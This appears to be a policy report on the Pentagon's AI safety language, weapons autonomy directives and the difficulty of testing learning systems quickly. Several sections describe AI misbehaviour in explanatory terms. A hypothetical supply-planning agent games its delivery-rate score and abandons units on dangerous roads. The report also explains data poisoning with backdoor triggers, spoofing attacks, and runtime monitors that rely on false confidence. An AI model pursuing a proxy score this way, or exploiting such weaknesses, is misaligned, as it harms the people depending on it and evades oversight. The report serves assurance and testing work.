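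If Shanahan is right, Minab is fairly good evidence that targeting moved too fast, but poor evidence that the models were at fault. A faster system passes on an old mistake sooner and leaves reviewers less time to check how old the information is. Feldstein estimated that reviewers had about seventy seconds per target on the first day, but this assumes that one team checked the targets one after another. Several teams working at once would have had longer. Shanahan also suggested that AI could have prevented such a mistake by comparing the target with public maps that showed a school.

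The argument cannot be settled by counting targets. Suppose a slow campaign strikes 300 targets and gets 2 percent wrong, while a fast one strikes 1,000 and gets 1 percent wrong. The fast campaign has half the error rate but makes ten errors instead of six. Whether it is better depends on what the other 990 strikes achieved. According to O'Connor, the US commander had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. That is a failure of strategy at least as much as of software. Shanahan had said early on that ten targets might be enough if they were the right ten.

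Earlier uses of Maven are not much easier to judge. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined its use in Somalia from December 2017 and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. He reports that harm increased after Maven was introduced, but the military still classifies which strikes used AI, so the increase may have had other causes. He also describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader in Syria, when Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, though it could not establish who was inside. The ground commander ordered an attack on the vehicle, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home, a claim the military rejected.

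### What the replies leave standing

Scharre acknowledges more fully than most critics that armed forces have their own reasons to reject unreliable weapons. Troops die when equipment fails, commanders want control of their forces, and military specifications often require more robustness than commercial ones. The US submarine force has an extremely low accident rate because of strict procedures, so a military under pressure from a dangerous rival can still put safety first.

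Self-interest is the strongest check on weapon failures when they are visible and hurt the people who chose the weapon, but it has limits even then. The Pentagon kept developing the Osprey through four crashes that killed 30 service members, and accidents outside combat accounted for nearly a third of US military deaths from 2006 to 2020. The check is much weaker when the victims are foreign civilians and the cause is an old database entry. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

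Slow testing also causes deaths, as the break-even calculation for delay showed. Critics who treat every shortened test as a failure have no good answer to this. Kane and Chaudhry avoid that mistake because they object only to removing barriers without building the capacity to evaluate what comes next.

Advocates of speed also argue that if China fields untested systems, American restraint will not make them safer and may leave US forces facing an enemy that acts faster. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if machines made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad". Scharre agrees that the United States should keep competing. But an unreliable Chinese system is a smaller threat than a reliable one, so a rival's carelessness does not justify American haste. Danzig proposed working with opponents on accident reporting and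 shared controls, which would not require the Pentagon to slow down.

These replies most weaken the claim that foreign competition causes the Pentagon to cut tests. Urgency clearly can lead to cuts, but a budget deadline was enough to cut the Osprey's tests, and the public record does not link a skipped AI test to a particular Chinese advance. The complaint about "AI safety" language is still good advice for anyone reading a supplier's documents, but there is little proof so far that such language has changed what the Pentagon fields.

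The claim about dependence holds up best. A military's interest in reliable tools cannot protect it from faults it has not found, and a rival's behavior has no bearing on whether American staffs can still work without Maven. The harm from delay may justify fielding a tool early, but not dismantling the older systems and dispersing the analysts before the tool has been shown to work. Keeping those systems and analysts for a while costs money and reduces efficiency somewhat, but it need not delay the new tool.

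## What the documents meant by AI safety

The Pentagon's 2018 strategy summary uses "AI safety" in a chapter title but never defines it, so readers have to infer its meaning from the promises in that chapter. A definition matters because nobody can show that a tool is safe without first deciding which faults would make it unsafe.

### The promises of 2018

Most of those promises are in a single paragraph on research. The Department of Defense planned to fund work on AI systems with a lower risk of accidents, more resistance to hacking and spoofing, "less unexpected behavior" and less bias. It also promised outputs that users could understand, and some attention to the effects of systems interacting.

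The Pentagon aimed to reduce accidents, meaning unintended harm such as a driverless truck running over a soldier. The same aim would apply equally to equipment without AI, such as a forklift. The Pentagon gave no current accident rate and no target.

Hacking means breaking into a system, while spoofing means feeding it false signals from outside, for example by painting a pattern on a tank so that a recognizer labels it a bus. Engineers in most industries would classify both as security problems. A military has good reason to count them as safety problems too, because an enemy can make a rare fault common. If only one paint pattern in a thousand fools a recognizer, its average error rate looks tiny, but an enemy who discovers that pattern can paint it on every tank.

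The meaning of "less unexpected behavior" depends on whose expectations count. A feature that the designer planned may still surprise the operator, and the phrase doesn't cover harmful behavior that everyone expects. Of all the promises, this one comes closest to what alignment researchers worry about, but it concerns whether a system's behavior surprises people rather than what goals the system has.

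Bias here probably means systematic error. For example, an image recognition system trained mostly on city traffic might repeatedly mistake farm trucks for military ones. The Pentagon did not specify who or what the bias might affect.

Explanations help an operator catch a system's errors but don't make those errors less frequent. For example, an explanation can show that an image recognizer reacted to a shadow instead of the vehicle beside it.

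The promise about interacting systems was the most ambitious. For example, a ship's defenses might fire on any aircraft that turns toward the ship, while a friendly drone turns toward any new radar signal to investigate it. Each could pass its own tests, but when the ship switched on its radar, the drone would turn toward it and the ship would shoot it down. To find such problems, testers have to try systems together, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 1,225 for fifty. The Pentagon promised to fund research on the other problems, but it promised only to "consider" these "emergent effects".

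In the same chapter, the Pentagon promised to use AI to protect civilians by giving commanders better information about the battlefield. The chapter on safety therefore covered harm that AI might prevent as well as harm it might cause. That is reasonable, but it means an official could defend early fielding as a safety measure.

The chapter opens with a commitment to "both near- and long-term AI safety", but the Pentagon did not explain either term. AI researchers at the time often used "long-term" safety to mean the dangers of future systems far more capable than people. The Pentagon may have borrowed the phrase from them, or it may have meant only research that would take years. The chapter's later commitments all make sense for the systems of 2018.

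### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 has a much more specific aim than the 2018 chapter. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is meant to reduce failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The term also covers unacceptable harm to bystanders.

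Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile sent against one particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous. A drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

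Both kinds must go through verification, validation and realistic testing, including a search for unanticipated emergent behavior. When engineers change a weapon after its initial operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. They check that operators can exercise judgment over the use of force, that test plans and later test results match the possible consequences of a failure, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that the weapon will stop or prompt for instructions if it can't complete an attack in the time its commander intended. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, provided they don't select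 people as targets.

The effect of the senior review is hard to judge. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and reported that a Pentagon official declined in January 2023 to comment on individual systems. Weapon makers may have stayed within the exempt categories, or the reviews may have been secret.

The definition of an unintended engagement also leaves it unclear whether some wrongful strikes count. If Jack Shanahan was right about the school at Minab, people selected the building because of an old database entry, and the missile hit what they had selected. The strike may still count, since nobody intended to attack children. But the weapon worked, so testing it would not have revealed the error.

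### What changed in 2023

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the January 2023 revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, annotated the new text, having led the group that drafted the original. The tests and the senior review survived, but the drafters of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) changed a good deal of wording:

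| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing achieves | It will "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | It will give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Outsiders | "Loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | Unauthorized parties "interfering" with the system |
| Tolerable failure | No level mentioned | "Acceptable levels", with no number |
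| AI | Not mentioned | Must follow the five ethical principles |
| Extra exemption from senior review | None | Supervised defense of drones and uncrewed vessels |

Replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" made the wording more accurate, because no finite set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave. The drafters explained that minimizing failure doesn't mean never engaging a target. They left the acceptable level of failure for others to set, and made the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

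In the 2012 text, "loss of control" meant an outsider taking over a weapon. The text often used the shortened phrase "loss of control of the system", which could suggest a machine that nobody controls, but this referred back to the full phrase. The 2023 wording removes the ambiguity.

Two additions strengthened the directive as a safety rule. The first requires designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the military's standard for system safety, so the Pentagon was moving toward traditional safety engineering in 2023, at least for weapons. The second requires officials to verify, before fielding a weapon, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The 2023 AI strategy also argued for quick updates, but the directive requires a demonstration that engineers can make them before anyone relies on them.

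The revision also requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Retraining a recognizer on a few more photographs probably wouldn't require a new review, but replacing its model might. Someone has to judge which changes are large enough.

The Deputy Secretary can still waive the senior review in an urgent case. The 2023 version no longer explicitly exempts the legal review from this waiver, but the waiver does not cover the separate sections that require legal review and testing. However, Secretary Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the tests, because they are Pentagon policy and not law.

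Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague review into a clear procedure, with a flowchart and an advisory working group, and added no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The clearer procedure could help both those who wanted faster adoption and those who wanted more assurance, because developers would waste less time and reviewers could more easily see which steps a developer skipped.

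The directive still applies only to weapons, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It therefore probably does not cover headquarters software that ranks targets, even though a missile crew may act on the ranking minutes later.

### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered another revision of the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days, until September 3, to revise it and must now review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not mention unintended engagements, the directive's subject since 2012, but it doesn't tell the Pentagon to remove that subject.

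A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) worried that the update might speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

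The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have issued one privately. Until a replacement is made public, the 2023 text is the latest public version, and Gallego's concerns remain predictions.

### How the five principles changed in drafting

Secretary Esper's ethical principles of February 2020 reach further than the weapons directive. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed them the previous October under the same five names. The Pentagon edited every one:

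| Principle | The Board's wording, 2019 | Adopted wording, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People remain responsible for use "and outcomes" | Personnel use judgment "and care" and remain responsible for use |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the system | "Relevant personnel" understand it |
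| Reliable | "Safety, security, and robustness" within a "domain of use" | "Safety, security, and effectiveness" within "defined uses" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown for "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior" |

Some of the Pentagon's edits strengthened the text. It changed "should" to "will"; the Board had written "should" because it could only recommend. The Pentagon's phrase "relevant personnel" can include operators as well as engineers. But the Pentagon weakened the first principle by dropping "outcomes", although a commander could fairly object to being responsible for an outcome that an enemy hacker caused.

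The "reliable" principle is the one that requires testing. The Board wanted the Pentagon to test and assure robustness, which means performance that holds up when conditions change. Esper's version replaced robustness with effectiveness, which means how well the system accomplishes its task. A truck detector that works on 95 percent of days may be effective on average even if it is useless in snow. Effectiveness still needs testing alongside robustness, because a system can perform consistently but badly in all conditions. The weapons directive does require robust AI, so the gap mainly affects AI that the directive doesn't cover.

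A "domain of use" naturally includes the place, the weather and the enemy, while a "use" may be only a task. An office that defines the use as "finding trucks in drone video" could test only in dry weather and claim to have met the principle. It could not if it added "in winter" to the definition. The adopted wording allows the Pentagon to include such conditions but doesn't require it to.

The Board also wrote that systems should be "tested and assured". The Pentagon changed this to "subject to testing and assurance", which could also describe a system that has not yet passed its tests.

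General-purpose AI can hardly meet the adopted principle, which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them throughout a system's life. GenAI.mil gives more than a million people a chatbot for almost any office task. Someone would have to list those tasks, or at least the risky ones, before anyone could test the chatbot on them.

The governable principle covers failures that testing missed. It calls for AI systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that can be disengaged or deactivated if they behave in unintended ways. The Board had specified "human or automated" disengagement. An automatic cutoff matters when a system acts faster than people can react. A missile defense battery, for example, might be designed to stop after two shots unless an operator confirms the threat. The adopted wording allows such a cutoff but doesn't mention it. Neither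 version guarantees that a person can stop the system, because an automatic cutoff alone would satisfy both.

The Board also singled out escalation, where a system's actions widen a conflict. For example, a border battery might correctly identify a foreign aircraft and fire a warning shot, and the other side might respond with a missile. A tester who counted only wrong identifications would find no error. The Pentagon's phrase "unintended behavior" is broad enough to include this case, but a tester who had read the Board's version would be more likely to look for it. The Pentagon may have removed the reference to escalation because the principles also apply to systems such as payroll software, which are unlikely to escalate a conflict.

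Finally, the Board wanted systems to avoid unintended "harm or disruption", which the Pentagon changed to "consequences". The new word is broader and less useful because it includes harmless surprises and leaves engineers without guidance on which consequences matter.

The Board seems to have meant ordinary safety engineering. Its model was the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which it said had operated for more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident that harmed people or marine life. It said it wasn't proposing to put AI in the nuclear enterprise. It also recommended research on "escalatory dynamics" and a university program on AI safety, security and robustness.

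The Board also recommended that the JAIC sort the Pentagon's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, a rule the 2023 strategy needed. Offices could then quickly adopt mature tools for low-risk uses and examine the others more carefully.

That strategy used the terms "reliability" and "governability" instead of "safety", and readers had to consult the principles to learn what those terms required.

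### A recognizer in snow and a planner with the wrong goal

Alignment researchers use "AI safety" to refer to another kind of fault, which the Pentagon's 2018 promises barely addressed.

The first is a target recognizer that finds 95 percent of enemy trucks in dry weather and 55 percent in snow. Its goal is right, but it performs badly in conditions missing from its training data. Testers can find this fault with photographs taken in snow, and engineers can correct it by adding such photographs to the training data.

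The second example is an agent that plans supply truck deliveries. A brigade needs 100 truckloads a week, 60 along a safe road where 99 percent of trucks get through and 40 along a road under fire where 70 percent do. The engineers want supplies to reach the troops, so they train the agent to maximize the share of dispatched trucks that arrive.

| Plan | Trucks sent | Trucks that arrive | Agent's score |
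|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use both roads | 100 | about 87 | 87% |
| Use only the safe road | 60 | about 59 | 99% |

The planner chooses the safe road every time, including in snow, at night and under jamming. Its score rises by 12 points, but the units at the end of the other road get nothing. The planner has not malfunctioned, and a test that measures the arrival rate would rank it above one that served the whole brigade.

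A better model makes the recognizer safer but may make the planner worse, because a clumsy agent would at least sometimes send trucks down the dangerous road by mistake. Frequent releases would not help if developers judged each one by the score, but they would if the hungry units could report what had happened and the developers understood that the goal was wrong.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when engineers choose the right one. Suppose they reward every truckload that reaches the troops, but all the roads in training are safe. "Deliver the supplies" and "keep to safe roads" then produce the same behavior, and the agent may learn either. Testers who use the same roads can't tell which goal it learned.

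The Pentagon's older wording partly covers this problem. The weapons directive counts a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed" as a failure, and the planner does not perform as intended. The planner's behavior also fits "unintended behavior" in the governable principle. But the directive doesn't apply to supply software, and the principle helps only after someone has noticed that the plan is bad.

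### The vocabulary of 2026

When Hegseth accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment" in January 2026, he brought the researchers' term into Pentagon policy without defining it. In the researchers' sense, he was accepting tools like the supply planner. He may have meant only that a new model would not suit military users perfectly, or that its maker's usage policies would not match the Pentagon's. An official deciding how much risk to accept would need to know which he meant, because the remedies differ. Engineers have to correct a wrong goal, training or a better interface may fix a poor fit, and lawyers can negotiate a usage policy.

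The June memorandum is more precise. The White House ordered national security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined each word:

| Property | Definition in brief | Recognizer in snow | Supply planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required under given conditions | Passes if the conditions exclude snow | Passes if the requirement is the arrival rate |
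| Robustness | Keeps up performance in varied conditions, including unplanned ones | Fails | Passes, because its score stays high |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives | Passes | Passes if it pursues the score that engineers gave it |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it | Passes if users can spot its misses | Passes if staff can see which units go without |

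The new term, steerability, covers what a system pursues as well as how well it performs. An agent that learned to avoid dangerous roads despite the right reward would not be steerable. But the definition starts from a "given set of objectives", so someone still has to ask whether those objectives are right. The original planner can satisfy all four definitions while a unit runs out of food.

Controllability best protects that unit because it includes monitoring outcomes as well as operation. A staff officer who watches only the arrival rate would think the planner was doing well, but one who watches deliveries to each unit would soon notice the problem.

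The White House used "assurance" to cover risks from suppliers as well as faults in the models. Under the same pillar, agencies must prevent any company from disabling a model the military depends on, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from losing a tool during an operation, but it could delay the repair of a dangerous fault that the company finds first, unless officials can approve changes quickly.

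The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the memorandum's call for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance. It is a departure from Hegseth's January memorandum, but closer to a return to the 2020 principles, which already called for testing across a system's whole life. The memorandum is also a little weaker than its publicity. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to assuring that "fielded systems are robust, steerable, controllable", while the memorandum requires agencies to assure that systems are *designed* to be so, which does not guarantee that they will be once fielded.

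The memorandum does not use the word "safety". It gave the Pentagon (working through the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that nobody was responsible for assurance is therefore too broad, although they were right about the lack of money. Those officials can draw on plenty of existing practice in testing robustness, since testers can change the weather, the terrain or the enemy's tactics and measure the result. A test of steerability has to establish what an agent will pursue in situations it has never encountered, and a high score in familiar situations doesn't show that.

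## Whether learning systems can be tested at the pace demanded

Advocates of speed and advocates of assurance disagree partly on the technical question of how fast testers can collect convincing evidence about a learning system. If testers need only days, the Pentagon can meet the 30-day target for new models with little loss of assurance. If each model needs months of trials, the Pentagon can meet the target only by fielding models without that evidence.

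The Pentagon's test officials doubt that the old methods can keep up. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. An earlier information sheet, the CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), calls it "impossible" to test all operating conditions.

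Engineers don't test an aircraft in all conditions either. They fly it at chosen speeds and altitudes and assume that it will behave similarly in between. They know from physics where that assumption fails, for example near the speed of sound. A learning system's output can change sharply after a tiny change in its input, so a recognizer can pass at two test points and fail between them. According to the guidebook, in most cases no theory predicts where these sharp changes will happen.

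### Nothing written to test against

Engineers can specify the score a truck recognizer must reach, but they can't write rules that identify a truck in every possible picture. The system learns from labeled examples instead, so if someone labels a hundred buses as trucks, it learns that mistake too.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the study for the Air Force, calls knowing which requirements to test against a "fundamental and persistent challenge". Project Maven had no formal requirements for model performance. Its testers measured each model, explained the results in terms the users understood, and agreed with them on whether the model was good enough. This approach is reasonable for software that helps analysts search video, because the analysts can judge whether it helps. But without set requirements, an outside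 tester has no grounds for declaring that a model has failed.

A written requirement can also be wrong. The guidebook's example is a chemical agent detector whose maker is rewarded when it detects attacks. Training then penalizes missed attacks so heavily that the detector may give too many false alarms to be usable. If it sampled the air once a minute and gave a false alarm 1 percent of the time, it would sound about 14 times a day, and troops would soon stop putting on their masks.

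The National Academies committee expected unnecessary delays if the Air Force wrote requirements for AI as rigidly as it does for hardware. It also warned that testers might reject a surprisingly good system because it missed one narrow target.

Even with a sensible requirement, government testers may not have enough access to the system. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that many research methods for testing AI don't suit the Pentagon because one organization builds the system and another tests it. For instance, a tester without the training data can't tell which conditions the data omitted.

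### The wrong pictures

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, reports a general's account of an Air Force trial in which an experimental target recognizer became less accurate when the test conditions changed. The recognizer first performed well on data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. On data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent.

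Major General Daniel Simpson, who gave these figures in a talk, did not say how many images the trial used or what the recognizer had scored at first. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the trial doesn't show which change made the recognizer perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data and didn't think the Air Force should give up on such tools.

The recognizer's false confidence is more worrying than its low score, because an operator who used that confidence to decide which results to check would probably have missed most of the errors.

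Project Maven had a similar problem in real operations. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The review does not define "success", so the percentages are best read as a measure of the drop.

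Neither drop came from randomly scattered errors. A change of terrain can give one unit mostly wrong answers while the software works normally for everyone else, and the unit most likely to be affected is one that has just arrived somewhere new. An average error rate of 30 percent does not show this difference and can be misread as meaning that every unit gets some wrong answers.

More data would help, but the review found that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images. As MITRE had warned, the military often can't collect representative ones. The National Academies committee considered it a "certainty" that fielded models would encounter conditions missing from their training data.

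### An enemy who chooses the input

Besides conditions such as snow, testing has to account for enemies who look for a recognizer's weaknesses. An enemy can spoof the system, which testers call evasion, or poison the data it learns from. A poisoned model can contain a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a symbol painted on a vehicle.

Random testing is very unlikely to find a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one ordinary image in a million, a test with 3,000 images has about a 0.3 percent chance of including it. The National Academies committee concluded that even the best available tests may miss some backdoors until someone triggers them. It also found that defenses mostly work against attacks that researchers already know, and that making a model harder to fool often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

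The committee also noted that much of the research on attacks assumes the attacker has free access to the model, which the normal protections around a military system should prevent. This is less reassuring when the Pentagon uses a commercial model, because an enemy who can buy access to a closely related model can practice attacks on it.

### New versions and different users

Most military models do not keep learning once they are in the field. Engineers retrain them and release a new version, and testers then run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything has become worse.

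In 2019 or 2020, Maven's testers held back a vision model update that users needed immediately, according to the National Academies study. The new version had scored below the one in use, although every earlier update had been an improvement. The team suspected that the test might be wrong, so it repeated the test with more data and got the same result. It later learned that the supplier had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had sent a poorly tested model. Engineers retrained the model, and the team tested it again and fielded it.

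The study gives neither the scores nor the length of the delay. Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, sat on its committee, so it's a friendly account. The episode is still the clearest public case of a test stopping a bad military AI update that people were impatient to have. The account also supports advocates of speed, because later versions of Maven's models usually needed shorter tests than the early ones.

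Users can change a system's performance as much as an update can. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a DARPA trial of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, so its accuracy no longer mattered.

In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for an air strike in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Testers who timed only the software would therefore record a large gain that might disappear if they timed the whole headquarters.

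Trials with people are slow because crews need training and rest. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and AI worked together.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system succeeds in each trial with probability *R*, its reliability. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. Testers who allow no failures want an unreliable system to have at most a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so they need *R*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where *R* is the lowest reliability they would accept. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

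*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*R*).

If the system passes that many trials without a failure, the testers can claim reliability of at least *R* with 95 percent confidence.

| Reliability to show | Trials without a failure | Trials for ten distinct conditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 290 |
| 99% | 299 | 2,990 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 29,950 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 299,560 |

Each condition needs its own trials because good results in one can hide bad results in another. Suppose a recognizer is perfect in nine conditions but fails one time in twenty in snow. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over all ten, only 30 take place in snow, and the recognizer has a 21 percent chance of passing all 30.

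A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true reliability of 99.5 percent, above the required 99 percent, would fail the 299-trial test more than three times in four. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim.

Whether testers can keep up depends mostly on what counts as a trial. If a new model arrives every 30 days and evidence from earlier models doesn't count, testers must run 2,990 trials in that time, or about 100 a day. Software can run 100 trials on stored pictures in minutes, but a test range that managed five live flights a day would need about 20 months to complete all 2,990.

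Stored pictures make trials easy to run, but the formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help testers predict the next. Running the same picture 299 times through a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one trial. Video has nearly the same problem, since a truck that the software recognizes in one frame will probably look much the same in the next.

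Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If testers have *N* frames in clips of *m* frames each, and *ρ* measures how closely results within a clip agree (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), the frames are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent trials. With 300 frames in ten clips of 30 and *ρ* at 0.8, that comes to about 12. Twelve successes show a reliability of only 78 percent, although the test report could truthfully state that the software had recognized 300 images out of 300.

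The formula also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Testing a system on desert pictures, however many, can't show how well it will perform in the jungle or against an enemy's deception.

The armed services have not agreed on how much evidence to require. Courtney found no joint standard for sample sizes, statistical methods or acceptable risk. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine failures, its testers would not have to read the Air Force's results. Courtney also reported that permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months. That process mainly concerns cybersecurity, so the Pentagon would often miss a 30-day target even if performance tests took no time.

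### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the binding rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI. According to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it.

The manual deals with most of these difficulties. Testers must keep a separate set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. They must record how often engineers retrain a model and how its performance changes. Live-fire tests must include data poisoning and evasion. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. The manual tells testers to seek access to training data and models through the contract, to help them see inside a system.

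The manual does not set a required reliability or number of trials. This is sensible because it covers everything from maintenance software to weapons, but someone still has to choose both for each program.

Testers must also build a case for how the system performs "across the full space" of its operations. The Department of Defense guidebook, published two months later, explains why testing alone can't establish this. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because the usual statistical designs make learning systems look more predictable than they are.

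### Ways to need fewer live trials

Simulation is the obvious substitute for live trials because testers can run thousands of attacks overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. A search program can find failures much faster than random trials by starting each run from the case that came closest to fooling the system in the last one. However, the search can't show how often failures occur, and finding none doesn't prove that there are none. The results also hold only for the simulated world. If the simulator's snow doesn't look like real snow to the sensor, running more simulations won't correct the error.

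Automated regression tests are the best way to keep up with monthly updates. Once testers have built a good set of cases, running a new model through it takes little effort, and a drop in the score is a strong reason to hold the update back. A good score is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model can still do what testers already thought to check, and it becomes less informative each time developers learn which cases they failed. The manual therefore requires testers to withhold some data from developers and encourages them to add to it over time.

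Monitoring a system in use can reveal conditions that nobody planned for. Some makers of self-driving cars record the moments when the software and the human driver disagree, then retrain the software on them. Military units can do something similar if they learn the right answer soon enough. An analyst can see immediately that image-recognition software has marked a rock by mistake, but finding out who was in a building hit by an air strike may take months or never happen.

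The manual also requires testers to support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. However, commercial monitoring tools are usually designed for a fast, constant network connection, which the National Academies committee didn't expect forward units to have in a crisis. Monitoring is therefore likely to be least reliable during the fighting, when errors matter most.

Limiting a system's operating conditions reduces the number of trials it needs. At 99 percent, a recognizer needs 2,990 trials if it is approved for ten conditions, but only 598 if it is approved for two. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general, made a related argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, saying that when AI has a narrow job, operators have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like and can check it.

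The guidebook describes an automatic version of such limits, called runtime assurance. Engineers pair the learning system with a simpler, more dependable one, and a monitor switches to the simpler system when the learning system's answer appears unreliable. Testers then have to check the monitor, the backup and the switch as well. In the Air Force trial, the recognizer reported high confidence in its wrong answers, so a monitor that relied on that confidence would not have helped, though one that detected the unfamiliar camera angle might have.

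A limit on how software may be used must also remain workable when a unit's orders change. If the Army approves software only for the desert and then sends the unit to the jungle, the commander must either stop using it or ignore the limit.

Staged release, in which one unit gets the system before the rest, limits the harm from common faults and produces evidence from real use, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a unit that uses it 300 times has about a 3 percent chance of seeing a failure. If the unit sees none, its clean record will encourage the other units to adopt the system.

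Finally, testers can use Bayesian statistics to count evidence from earlier versions. They start with a belief about the system's reliability and update it after each trial. If they begin by treating every reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, they need 298 successes in a row to be 95 percent sure that reliability is at least 99 percent. If the previous version passed 299 trials and they count each as half a new one, they need only 148 from the new version.

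If testers count trials of the old version in full, they need no new ones and may miss a harmful change. Under that rule, Maven's testers would have approved the bad update without running it. How much the old trials should count depends on how much the new version differs from the old one. A company that updates a commercial model may not tell its customers what it changed, and without that information the old trials should count for very little.

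### Language models

The Pentagon had less testing guidance for the models it most wanted to adopt quickly. Manual 5000.101 excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and said it would be updated when test procedures matured. Other test rules still applied, but they were not written for language models. The 2025 guidebook described testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". It noted that people often use these models for tasks their developers never trained them to do, so testers have to find out which tasks a model can do and how well it does them.

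Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, had raised the problem in 2023. In May he said he was "scared to death" of generative AI, partly because people would believe false statements that sounded authoritative, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In August he asked hackers to help find out how language models break, The Decoder reported. Without that knowledge, he said, the Pentagon could not set its "acceptability conditions", meaning what a model must achieve before anyone relies on it. The following March he told Congress that making the models accurate and useful would be his successor's "biggest charge", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024).

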